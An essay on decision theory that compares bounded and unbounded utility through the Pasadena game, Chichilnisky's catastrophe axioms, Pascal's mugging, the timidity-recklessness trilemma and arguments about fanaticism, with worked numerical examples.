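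Christiano agrees that one can reject the premise about gambles, but doubts that this helps, because our uncertainty about quantities like the number of happy people already seems to diverge in the same way as the St Petersburg game. The problem would then already affect everyday choices. De Blanc's theorem supports this for an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't show what people's beliefs are or should be. If the probability of vast outcomes falls fast enough, unbounded utility is consistent, although changing what happens in even the least probable worlds could still reverse any choice.

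### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004) invented a gamble similar to the one that is both better and worse than nothing. In their *Pasadena game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is even. With utility equal to money, the expected utility is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms sum to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Reordering them can make the sum any value, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. Expected utility theory therefore leaves the game's value undefined. It also doesn't rank the Pasadena game below the Altadena game, even though every result is one dollar better in the Altadena game.

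The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested valuing the game by its average result over many plays. With enough plays, that average is very probably close to $0.69, or $1.69 for the Altadena game. Easwaran calls these figures the games' weak expectations and proposes them as a guide to a single play as well.

Sprenger and Heesen object that "very probably" leaves out a set of results with some small probability ε, and that the choice of this set is arbitrary. One could instead leave out the worst results, with the same total probability. This limits the losses but not the gains, so the averaged game has infinite value. Leaving out the best results makes it infinitely bad. Insisting on leaving out equal amounts at both ends would beg the question. In games like this, an agent with unbounded utility must decide which small set of worlds to neglect before it can neglect one, and it can get any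 answer it wants by choosing the set to suit.

They then show that a bound restores the role of the weak expectation. Suppose every agent in a finite group has a bounded, continuous utility function that always increases with money, and each is offered the average result of n plays. As n grows, the sure payment that each agent considers equally good approaches $0.69, even though their utility functions may be very different.

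The proof uses the perturbation argument. Let C be the largest absolute value that any of the agents' utilities can take. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the average is close enough to $0.69 for its utility to be within a small distance δ of the utility of $0.69. In the other worlds, the two utilities differ by at most 2C. The expected utility of the averaged game is therefore within

(1 − ε)δ + 2Cε

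of the utility of $0.69. Both δ and ε can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. It no longer matters which worlds make up the improbable set, because no set with probability ε can contribute more than 2Cε.

Even with a bound, the value of a single Pasadena game depends on how much each agent cares about very large gains and losses, and Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in disagreement about it. All the agents do prefer one Altadena game to one Pasadena game, since each result is a dollar better and their expected utilities are now finite. They need more plays to agree on a price when the bound is higher. If the bound C is a million times higher, the probability ε of a misleading average must be a million times smaller to keep 2Cε the same, and that takes more plays.

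## The objection that catastrophes are neglected

A bound on utility limits how much an improbable set of worlds can contribute to a comparison. This limit protects the agent from muggers and infinite gambles, but Chichilnisky considers it a defect. She worries about catastrophes such as extreme climate change, which are improbable, enormous and irreversible, so nobody can learn about them by trial and error. She argues that expected utility gives such events too little weight, and that cost-benefit analysis is therefore biased against projects that would prevent them.

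### Three axioms and a second term

Chichilnisky proposes three axioms for any rule that ranks options by giving each a score, W:

1. The score is linear in the option's utilities, and options with nearly equal utilities in every world have nearly equal scores.
2. The ranking is sensitive to rare events. There is at least one strict preference that changes on a set of worlds can reverse, however small a limit one puts on the set's probability.
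3. The ranking is sensitive to frequent events, so it doesn't depend only on what happens in improbable worlds.

Expected utility satisfies the first and third axioms, but her lemma shows that it violates the second when utility is bounded. She proves that a rule satisfying all three must have the form

W(a) = λ · EU(a) + (1 − λ) · Φ(a)

where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second term, Φ, also averages the option's utilities, but it uses a *purely finitely additive measure* in place of ordinary probabilities.

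Suppose, for example, that the worlds differ only in the size of the next meteorite, which is 1 tonne, 2 tonnes, 3 tonnes and so on without end. Such a measure assigns zero to each size, and therefore to any finite range of sizes, but 1 to all the sizes together. An ordinary probability can't do this, because countable additivity would make the total zero as well. The measure also assigns 1 to "more than n tonnes" for every n, although the ordinary probability of that event shrinks to zero as n grows. If an option's utility approaches some level as the meteorites get larger, Φ equals that level.

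Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100 and λ is 0.9. Without a shield, the agent's utility is 60 unless the meteorite is larger than n tonnes, in which case it is 0. With a shield, its utility is 59 in every world. If the probability of a meteorite that large is one in a billion, going without the shield has the higher expected utility, by almost 1. But going without scores just under 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54, while the shield scores 59, so the agent builds the shield, and would do so even if the probability were one in a googol.

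Options whose utility never settles are harder to score. If utility alternated between 0 and 100 as the size increased, Φ would have to assign some figure in between, and there is no general formula for choosing it. Chichilnisky (2009) acknowledges in *Catastrophic risks* that the general construction depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that some objects exist without giving a method for constructing them. In some cases, no algorithm can compute which option the agent should choose.

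When Φ is an average, as it is here, the whole score is an expected utility calculated with different probabilities. The agent in the example chooses as if meteorites above any given size had a probability of at least 0.1. The set is not improbable under those probabilities, so the perturbation argument doesn't show that the agent can neglect it. The dispute is therefore about how much weight the largest meteorites deserve. An agent that thinks they have a probability of one in a billion, but chooses as if it were at least one in ten, needs a reason for the difference.

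### What the lemma implies about catastrophes

The lemma's ε depends on the two options being compared, so the lemma does not imply that an agent ignores every catastrophe below some probability. Suppose a catastrophe with probability p would lower the agent's utility by the whole range R, and a precaution would prevent it. Preventing the catastrophe raises expected utility by pR, so the agent should take the precaution whenever its other effects lower expected utility by less than pR, however small p is.

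For example, suppose an asteroid has a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing human extinction in a given year, and the agent would lose the equivalent of 10¹⁴ happy days if that happened, about a third of what ten billion people would enjoy in 80 years. The agent should then be willing to give up to a million happy days for complete protection that year, so it isn't ignoring asteroids.

Some of Chichilnisky's examples of undervalued catastrophes don't depend on small probabilities. She cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cost about 2% of economic value, and a calculation that losing all irrigation water and agricultural produce in the United States would reduce the country's gross domestic product by at most 2.5%. These figures are low because they measure losses by economic output. An agent that considered a famine much worse than the lost output could assign it a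 much lower utility.

Another example is an electricity company that wants to maximise its expected throughput and minimise the probability of a blackout. Chichilnisky says this conflicts with expected utility. But if the company trades off the two aims at a fixed rate, it is maximising expected utility, with a fixed penalty in every world where there is a blackout.

She also applies the second term to the Allais paradox, in which people's choices violate expected utility theory. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Chichilnisky explains the first preference by giving extra weight to the 1% chance of nothing. But suppose a draw from the same 100 tickets decides every gamble. Then reducing the prize on the same 66 tickets from $2,400 to nothing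 turns the first pair of options into the second. By her first axiom, this lowers both scores by the same amount, so the agent's preference can't switch, whatever the second term is.

### Finitely many worlds

If there are only finitely many worlds, each with a positive probability, the second term is zero, because a purely finitely additive measure assigns zero to each world and therefore to any finite set of worlds. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, accept that expected utility is adequate when the probabilities of all the events under consideration stay above some positive level, and they call the second axiom an empty requirement in that case. Strictly, no rule can satisfy the axiom, because any set less probable than the least probable world is empty, so changing outcomes on it changes nothing.

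For finite choices, they suggest something similar to a weighted average of expected utility and the utility of the worst possible outcome. This gives weight to a catastrophe in a single world, whatever its probability. But the worst outcome's utility is not a linear function of an option's utilities, so the rule violates the first axiom and her theorem doesn't support it.

### Asteroids and global warming

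In *Asteroids*, Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) compare global warming with the impact of an asteroid 16 kilometres across, which happens about once every 100 million years. They assume that an impact would permanently reduce output by $120 trillion a year and that no impact will occur in the next 30 years. The table shows their estimates of the expected losses, discounted to the present. Rapid warming costs the United States $2 trillion a year, while gradual warming does damage that builds up over a century.

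| Discount rate | Asteroid impact | Rapid warming | Gradual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $500 million | $65 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 5% | $92 million | $38 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| 10% | $4 million | $18 trillion | $900 billion |

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger object that these figures make a threat of extinction count for less than the Chernobyl accident, which cost more than $140 billion. They add a second term, in which they value extinction at $600 trillion and weight it by one in 100,000, giving $6 billion. They therefore conclude that spending on asteroids should be $170 million a year instead of $3.9 million, or about a tenth of spending on global warming.

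The arithmetic doesn't support this conclusion. They put the cost of global warming at $66 trillion, and $6 billion is about one eleven-thousandth of that. The same fraction of the $1.7 billion then spent each year on global warming is about $155,000, which is less than the existing spending on asteroids. An ordinary expected-value calculation supports the conclusion better. If extinction costs $600 trillion and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ a year, complete protection is worth $6 million a year. The figures in the table are low because they are discounted and count only lost output.

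The $600 trillion also doesn't come from the theorem. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger treat probabilities as frequencies over time, so the second term should depend on the infinitely distant future. But they expect the sun to destroy the planet in about a billion years. A purely finitely additive measure of the kind they describe assigns zero to all the time before then, and every policy has the same result afterwards.

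They recognise that with a large weight on extinction, such as one half, the second term would be $300 trillion, and spending that much would leave nothing for other purposes. They therefore recommend spending only as much as would usefully improve protection, which many experts put at about ten times current spending. An agent that maximises expected utility would also stop when further spending no longer helped.

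### Paying people to risk death

In 1998, Chanel e-mailed members of a French research centre in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly, and to say whether they would swallow one of their own choosing for €152,450. Chanel and Chichilnisky report that 33 of the 64 respondents refused. In 2009, 57 of the original respondents and 63 new ones answered the same question, and 77 of these 120 people refused. Of the 57, 12 had switched from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had children in the meantime.

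If utility rises in proportion to money, anyone who refuses must value their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output in 1998. Estimates of the value of a life from other research usually lie between $1.7 million and $7 million. At $5.5 million per life, compensation for a one-in-a-billion risk of death would be about half a cent.

But the refusals are compatible with bounded utility. An agent should refuse if death would lower its utility by more than about a billion times what the money would add. The money may add almost nothing for someone like the respondent, now married with twins, who wrote "fully happy and I want nothing more". *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks*, by Chichilnisky and Julien Blasco, concedes that risk aversion can explain some refusals. With the utility function −e^(−γx), where x is wealth in dollars, including the value of life,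 and γ is about three millionths, someone whose life is worth $7 million would be indifferent to the offer. This function is bounded if wealth can't be negative.

Blasco and Chichilnisky claim that some respondents would have refused at any probability, which expected utility can't explain if the money has any value. But the experiment tested only one probability, so a refusal doesn't show what the person would do at a smaller one.

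To model such people, Blasco and Chichilnisky represent the pills as a line, with the deadly pill as the first unit, and put all of the second term's weight on points arbitrarily close to the start. If life is worth $3 million and the reward is $220,000, an agent with λ below about 0.93 then refuses however small the probability of death. The model gives death extra weight only because Blasco and Chichilnisky chose to put the weight there. The axioms would equally allow them to put it on points inside a harmless pill, and the agent would then accept.

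In *The influence of fear in decisions*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009) tried to measure the effect of fear more directly. They asked 50 students to imagine being kidnapped and to compare periods of detention, and excluded eight for inconsistent answers. After questions about shorter periods, the students considered a gamble between three months of detention and 40 years. They had to name the probability of 40 years that would make the gamble just as bad as a certain detention of a given length, longer than three months. If the certain detention is nine months, someone who minds every month equally should answer 6/477, or about 1.3%.

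Seventeen of the remaining 42 students gave answers within a factor of five of what their earlier answers predicted. Six gave probabilities above that range and 19 gave probabilities below it, including ten who answered zero. Taken literally, zero means that three months in detention is as bad as the longer period. These ten students may have meant that they would accept the longer period to avoid any risk of 40 years.

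Chanel and Chichilnisky argue that only Chichilnisky's theory explains the zeros. However, it is hard to find an answer that would count against the theory, because λ can differ from person to person and answers near 50% count as signs of confusion. The theory therefore also fits the other answers, including the ones that are too high. The prediction for 40 years also extrapolates in a straight line from much shorter periods. Under expected utility, someone who thinks losing most of their adult life is far worse than its length alone suggests should give a lower probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky call the experiment a "very preliminary attempt", and the students received €15 whatever they answered.

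Both experiments are hypothetical, and even reliable findings about what people choose would not show what they ought to choose. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, distinguishes descriptive theories, which must explain observed behaviour, from prescriptive ones, which must offer appealing guidance. One respondent who switched to accepting the pill had noticed taking much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards. A considered change of mind like this seems more relevant to rationality than the number of refusals, though the parents who switched the other way had reasons too.

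### The second term and Pascal's mugging

A mugger could exploit an agent that gives fixed weight to the worst possible outcome. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100, the agent is at 60, and λ is 0.9. The mugger threatens to bring about the worst outcome unless the agent pays. If the threat has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, refusing scores about 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54. If paying removes the threat and there are no other dangers, paying scores 60 minus the payment. The agent would therefore pay as much as 6 units, even if the probability were one in a googolplex. An agent that maximises expected utility would pay at most 60 × 10⁻¹⁶ units.

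With a purely finitely additive second term, the result depends on how the agent describes the threat. If the mugger carries out the threat in just one world, that world gets no extra weight. But if there is an endless series of less and less probable ways he might carry it out, the second term could put all its weight on the tail of that series, and the agent would again pay up to 6 units. Another agent with the same probabilities and the same λ could put the weight elsewhere and refuse to pay.

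The second term also applies to gains, because the axioms cover rare events in general. The far end of a series of fantastic promises could therefore receive the same weight as a rare catastrophe. If the promised utilities approached 100, the agent above would give up more than 4 units for them. Chichilnisky's assumption that utility is bounded limits how much the agent would give up, but that amount no longer shrinks with the probability, which was the agent's main protection against the mugger.

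### Losses that should not have a price

One can defend Chichilnisky's intuition without her theorem. Perhaps some losses are so serious that nobody should risk them for a trivial gain, however small the risk. It seems wrong to accept any added chance of human extinction for one cent, and calculating how small the chance must be may seem to miss the point. Nobody can make up for an irreversible loss by winning similar gambles later, so an appeal to good average results over many gambles is less persuasive.

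Chanel and Chichilnisky would reject any probability of death for one cent, but they think a sick person may reasonably take a dangerous medicine that could cure an otherwise incurable cancer. Chichilnisky's formula allows for this difference because changes on a sufficiently improbable set of worlds can lower an option's score by at most slightly more than (1 − λ)R, so a large enough benefit can outweigh them. The second axiom alone doesn't imply that one cent is too little, because it requires only that improbable changes can reverse some preference, and doesn't specify which.

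The problem with refusing every risk for a trivial gain is that almost everything one does carries some risk of death. A person could die while walking across a room to pick up a coin or while staying in the chair. If death is possible either way, both options have the same worst outcome, so it can't distinguish them and the choice depends on expected utility. This would happen in the pill experiment too, since people who refuse the pill could still die of something else that day. One could count only risks above a certain size, but this brings back the problems of discarding small probabilities.

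A bounded agent can satisfy much of the intuition by giving catastrophes a very low utility. In Arrow's example of the cent and the risk of death, such an agent accepts the cent only if the added risk is extremely small, so it disagrees with Chichilnisky's defender only about the smallest risks. But the position of the lower bound matters a great deal. According to Chanel and Chichilnisky, the economists Buchholz and Schymura found that catastrophes play no role in decisions if the utility function is bounded below, and dominate them if it isn't. The first result is a good reason to check that a utility function chosen for convenience places extinction low enough, but it doesn't show that every bounded function places it too high.

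### Hammond's alternative

Hammond conjectures that a theory with three components could give catastrophes special treatment without giving up countable additivity.

The first component, which builds on work by Jones-Lee from 1974, is a critical probability of catastrophe beyond which no compensation is enough. Bounded utility gives a simple version of this. Suppose money can raise an agent's utility by at most D, and a catastrophe would lower it by L. Accepting a probability p of the catastrophe in return for money then gains at most (1 − p)D − pL, which is negative when

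p > D/(D + L)

Above this level, no sum of money is enough. If D is less than about a billionth of L, the agent would refuse the deadly pill gamble for any amount. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore refuse a particular risk for any sum, although it would still accept a small enough risk for a given sum.

Hammond's second component gives rare events infinitesimal probabilities, so they only break ties, as in the theory of Blume and colleagues. Hammond has proved a theorem of this kind for finitely many worlds, and his conjecture requires extending it to infinitely many. This approach gives rare catastrophes even less influence than standard expected utility does, since the agent would accept an infinitesimal risk of death for a cent. It therefore can't support Chichilnisky's claim that no risk of death is small enough to accept for so little.

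The third component concerns events that the agent has not imagined, as Europeans had not imagined black swans before a Dutch expedition saw them in Australia in 1697. An agent can't assign a probability to a world it hasn't thought of, but it can expect to revise its model and can choose the option it expects to rate highest afterwards. Hammond represents this with "enlivened" decision trees, which gain branches as the agent discovers new possibilities. He notes that this method still lacks an axiomatic justification. The method addresses a kind of neglect that Chichilnisky's second term does not, because her formula applies only to worlds the agent has already described.

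## What a bound costs

Chichilnisky objects that a bounded agent cares too little about catastrophes, while Beckstead and Thomas worry that it cares too little about great gains. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

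Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. If every ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of choice under risk has one of three unwelcome features:

- It is *timid*. For some prize, no increase in its size can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
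- It is *reckless*. Any sure good, however great, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is *non-transitive*. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An agent that maximises expected utility ranks its options by a single number, so its preferences are transitive. It is therefore reckless if its utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one.

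### Where a bounded agent stops

Suppose the prizes are lives, the agent's utility is again u(N) = N/(N + 10¹⁰), and a failed gamble means extinction, with utility 0. An agent that has N lives for certain will risk them for M lives if the risk is below

1 − u(N)/u(M)

| Lives already certain | Greatest risk accepted for ten times as many | Greatest risk accepted for any number |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 45% | 50% |
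| 10¹¹ | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 10¹² | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| 10¹³ | 0.09% | 0.0999% |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.009% | 0.01% |

If the devil starts with a ticket for one life, this agent accepts 13 swaps and holds a 98.7% chance of 10¹³ lives. It refuses the next swap, however many lives it offers, because a 0.1% risk is now slightly more than the agent would accept for any gain. Smaller risks only delay the refusal, so if each swap lowered the probability by one part in a billion, the agent would stop at 10¹⁹ lives.

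The agent refuses the new ticket because its two options are nearly tied. At 10¹³ lives its utility is already 0.999, so more lives can add at most 0.001. In the worlds where the new ticket works, ten times as many lives add only 0.0009. The worlds where it fails have a probability of 0.001 and can shift the comparison by almost 0.001, which is enough to decide the choice. The agent therefore gives improbable worlds more influence here than an agent that counts every life equally would.

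Stopping with a 98.7% chance of ten trillion lives doesn't look foolish, but the same flatness affects choices at ordinary probabilities. Suppose the outcomes of two options depend on a fair coin toss. Option A gives 10²¹ lives on heads and one on tails, and option B gives 10⁸⁰ on heads and none on tails. B's extra lives on heads add about 10⁻¹¹ to utility, while A's single life on tails adds 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent chooses A. Beckstead and Thomas use a similar case, with years of happiness and a second of misery, to argue that timid theories are implausibly averse to risk.

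They also give an argument in small steps. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. Someone proposes changing the machine so that it saves 10,000 people but fails 1% of the time, in which case it saves 999. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. Each change seems plainly good. The agent with the function above accepts the first 19 changes and refuses the twentieth. It passes up a 9.9% chance of raising the number saved from 10²² to 10²³ because of a 0.1% chance that the machine would save 980 people instead of 981.

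### A case in favour of the bound

In an online essay, a defender of bounded utility gives a case in which caution seems right. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. An agent that counts every life equally takes the gamble because its expected number of lives is ten times as large. The defender expects almost everyone to find that crazy. The case has none of the extreme probabilities of Pascal's mugging, so neither doubts about the mugger's honesty nor a rule for discarding small probabilities can explain why people would refuse the gamble.

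This is good evidence against counting every life equally, but weaker evidence for a bound. If utility rose with the logarithm of the number of lives, the sure civilisation would have a utility of 100 and the gamble an expected utility of 10.2, so an agent with that unbounded function would also refuse the gamble. It would accept only if the prize were more than about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives. Only refusing a 10% chance of any number of lives, however large, would show that utility is bounded.

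Recklessness has another drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Since an infinite prize is better than any finite one, a reckless agent prefers even a tiny chance of it to any sure finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is unattainable and must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to attain it. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and continue as long as they thought success had any chance. A bounded agent would stop once that chance was too small.

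### Gambling near the lower bound

When things are very bad, a lower bound makes the agent seek risk. Suppose N lives of misery have a utility of −N/(N + 10¹⁰). If 10¹³ people are certain to live in misery, the agent's utility is about −0.999 and can't fall by more than another 0.001. The agent therefore prefers a gamble with a 0.1% chance of preventing all the misery and a 99.9% chance of extending it to 10²⁰ people, or to any larger number.

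Beckstead and Thomas find this *negative timidity* even harder to accept than the positive kind, because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate. An agent could avoid negative timidity by bounding its utility only from above, but would then have no protection against a mugger who makes threats.

### Remote facts

A bounded agent's choices can also depend on people it can't affect. If utility depends on the total number of good lives, distant and past lives use up part of the range. Suppose B people live well elsewhere. With the function above, their existence affects the agent's choices exactly as if the constant 10¹⁰ in the formula became 10¹⁰ + B. (All the differences in utility also shrink by a common factor, which changes no choice.)

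The table shows how this affects a choice between adding ten billion lives for certain and a chance of adding 100 billion.

| Good lives elsewhere | Smallest chance of 100 billion lives that the agent prefers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One million | 54.998% |
| 10 billion | 40% |
| 100 billion | 17.5% |
| 10 trillion | 10.1% |
| Any number, if every life counts equally | 10% |

Philosophers have used ancient Egypt to raise this kind of objection to theories that rank populations by average welfare. It seems absurd that a choice between two policies today could depend on whether an extra million people flourished under the pharaohs. For the agent in the table, a million Egyptians change the choice only if the chance of success is between 54.998% and 55%, where the two options are almost tied anyway, but a hundred billion lives elsewhere can change a clear preference.

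The last rows also support an argument that the defender of bounded utility discusses. People often say that saving 20,000 birds is worth ten times as much as saving 2,000, because both numbers are small compared with all the birds there are. By the same reasoning, if an agent can affect only a small part of a vast universe, a smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over the effects the agent can have. The agent then chooses almost as if every life counted equally. The defender is sympathetic to this argument but doubts that people can influence only a tiny part of what they care about. The argument also doesn't apply to very large effects, such as those Pascal's mugger promises.

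Near-linearity makes the agent much less timid, but it also removes some of the protection against tiny chances of huge prizes. If 10²⁰ people live well elsewhere, the agent will give up one life for a chance only slightly above 10⁻²⁰ of a large enough prize. Without those people, the chance would have to be above 10⁻¹⁰.

Uncertainty about remote facts can also lead the agent to prefer long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose the histories have a one in 100,000 chance of being false, and there have been 10¹³ good lives if they are true but 10¹⁰ if they are false. The agent would rather save 1,000 people if the histories are false than 2,000 if they are true, because one more life adds about 250,000 times as much utility in the worse world.

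### A distant galaxy

The strangest examples arise when remote facts and the agent's success depend on the same event. The case below, which follows a construction by Beckstead and Thomas, involves a distant galaxy that the agent can't affect.

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives in the distant galaxy | 10¹³ | 0 | 0 |
| Added by option A | 0 | 10¹³ | 0 |
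| Added by option B | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |

Option B is 500 times as likely to succeed as option A and would add 100 times as many lives. But the galaxy is already full in exactly the worlds where B succeeds, so B adds only about 0.001 to utility there. Option A adds 0.999 in worlds with a probability of 0.001. The expected utilities are 0.5005 for A and 0.49999 for B, so the agent chooses A, though it would choose B if the galaxy were empty. In a summary of the paper, Francis calls the corresponding result for saving lives "very hard to believe".

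The example depends on the correlation between the galaxy's 10¹³ lives and the agent's success. If those lives were certain, or independent of the agent's success, B would win easily. Outcomes in places with no causal contact are rarely correlated, although a common cause such as an unknown law of physics could link them.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a more general reply. The objection relies on *separability*, the principle that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better, even if the number of those lives is uncertain. Building on earlier proofs, Russell shows that separability conflicts with *stochastic dominance* if only the number of lives matters. Stochastic dominance is the weak assumption about risk that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach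 some.

The proof uses three lotteries. W is a St Petersburg game in which 2ⁿ people live well if the first heads comes on toss n. X and Y have the same probabilities as W but one fewer person in each outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, W here together with W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here together with Y there.

An extra coin flip can now decide how the results of X and Y line up. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives 2 × 2ⁿ − 1, and if it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but X and Y together give 2 × 2ⁿ lives in every world, the same as the two copies of W. So X and Y together can't be better than the two copies of W.

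So some dependence on remote facts seems unavoidable for any theory on which only the number of lives counts. This only partly defends the bounded agent, because the proof needs lotteries with infinitely many possible results. When the number of possible results is finite, an agent that counts every life equally satisfies separability, while the bounded agent can violate it, as in the small table above.

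Some bounded functions avoid the problem for known facts. Russell gives the example U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives. Adding a fixed number of distant lives multiplies every utility by the same positive factor, so it changes no choice. But the function has to keep the same shape when lives of misery make the total negative, and there it falls without limit, which makes the agent reckless about misery. Russell proves more generally that, given several other plausible principles, ignoring known remote facts leads to recklessness about gains, losses or both.

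Another option is to give nearby and distant lives separate bounded utilities and add them. This satisfies separability completely, but no improvement in the distant galaxy, however vast, could make up for some large losses nearby. Moving happy people from one region to the other could also make the world better or worse, even if their lives would be just as good in either place, which seems a serious drawback.

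### Better for no one and worse for someone

Kosonen also finds that an agent must sometimes violate *ex ante Pareto* if it ranks outcomes by total well-being and its utility is a bounded function of that total. Under this principle, an option is better than another if, given the risks each person faces, it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

Suppose an agent can give Alice either a well-being of 10 for certain or a gamble on a fair coin, which gives her 13 on heads and 9 on tails. Unless she is very averse to risk, the gamble is better for her. The same coin also determines the total well-being of many other people, which is 10¹⁰ on heads and zero on tails, whatever the agent chooses.

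If the agent's utility is W/(W + 10¹⁰), where W is total well-being, an extra unit of well-being adds only a quarter as much utility on heads as on tails. Alice's possible gain of 3 therefore counts for less than her possible loss of 1, and the agent doesn't let her take the toss. If the others' total on heads were 10¹³, the agent would refuse even if she stood to gain a million times what she risked.

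This policy benefits nobody, though a defender might call it insurance because the agent is protecting well-being in the worlds with the least of it. The other people get the same in either case, and Alice gets a worse prospect.

Making Alice more cautious doesn't remove the conflict. Kosonen considers a gamble in which Alice has an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being. If taking it were at least as good for the world at every level of background well-being, each further equal increase would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no upper bound. If refusing it were always at least as good, utility would have no lower bound. An agent whose utility is bounded above and below must therefore favour the gamble at some background levels and oppose it at others. Alice's prospects are the same at every level, so at some level the agent's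 ranking must conflict with what is better for her.

This fits a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If expected utility theory holds for each person and for society, and society respects the Pareto principle, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, that sum has no bound. An agent that wants a bound must therefore give up the Pareto principle or stop adding up well-being. Ranking populations by average well-being would avoid the conflict if individual utilities are bounded, but that view has other implausible results, including the one about Egypt. Kosonen also shows that discarding small probabilities violates the Pareto principle, so the conflict with that principle is no reason to prefer discarding them to bounding utility.

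### Arguments for fanaticism

In recent work, the view that one should be reckless is often called *fanaticism*. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history archaeologists know less well than Egypt's. Russell sets out the argument in three steps.

1. Suppose an agent isn't fanatical. Then there is some long shot that it considers no better than a safe option, although the long shot's prize is enormous.
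2. Add the agent's uncertainty about how well people lived in the Indus Valley. If extremely good and extremely bad histories are both probable enough, the long shot can become at least as likely as the safe option to bring the world's total to any given level, and more likely for some levels. By stochastic dominance, the agent must now prefer it.
3. Suppose research would settle the valley's history. If known remote facts don't matter, the agent will find the long shot no better than the safe option whatever the research reveals.

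So the agent prefers the long shot now, even though it knows that it would not prefer it after any possible discovery. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. An agent with the utility function u(N) avoids this result because it rejects the third step. Finding that the valley had been extremely populous would make this agent more willing to take risks, as in the table of remote lives, so it would prefer the long shot after some discoveries.

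Russell adds that fanatics can't use the argument either. The argument assumes that an option can't be better overall if it is no better given each possible answer to some question. Under fanaticism, a St Petersburg game is better than any prize that it, or a slightly improved version of it, can yield. This breaks the rule, and it is also why unbounded utility conflicts with Savage's seventh axiom. Stochastic dominance and the rule together therefore imply that fanaticism is false, so the argument's premises contradict one another.

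A weaker version of the rule, which covers only questions with finitely many answers, is compatible with fanaticism and helps to support it. Russell regards the debate as unstable because general principles count against fanaticism while restricted forms of the same principles count for it. He doesn't claim to know which side is right, but he thinks fanaticism has lost much of the elegance that once made it appealing, while bounded theories can keep some of the general principles.

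Beckstead and Thomas describe how uncertainty about what is valuable can also lead to recklessness. Suppose an agent gives some credence to several theories of value, each of which ranks options by expected utility. If the agent also maximises expected utility, and always respects a preference that no theory opposes, then by Harsanyi's theorem its utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. One unbounded theory makes this sum unbounded, however little credence it has, provided that the others don't count its prizes as bad. An agent can avoid this by following only the theory it finds most credible, but a small change in its credences could then reverse its choices.

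### Small shifts in ordinary probabilities

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) questions whether a bound even provides the protection that is supposed to justify these drawbacks. Real choices are seldom between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vast one, though most discussions compare the two. A candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without a particular person's vote and very slightly more with it. The same holds for efforts to prevent human extinction. People who think it fanatical to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one should object equally to giving it up for a tiny increase in a moderate chance.

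In such cases a bounded agent can be more extreme than one that counts every life equally. Suppose the future holds either 10³⁰ happy lives or 10³⁰ lives of misery, with equal probability, and the agent uses the two bounded functions above. It can either add a billion happy lives whichever future occurs, or move 10⁻⁴⁰ of probability from the bad future to the good one.

Both futures are so close to the bounds that a billion extra lives add only about 10⁻⁴¹ to expected utility. The shift moves probability from a future with utility near −1 to one with utility near 1, which adds 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The bounded agent therefore gives up the billion lives for the shift. An agent that counts every life equally values the shift at only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a life, so it chooses the extra lives.

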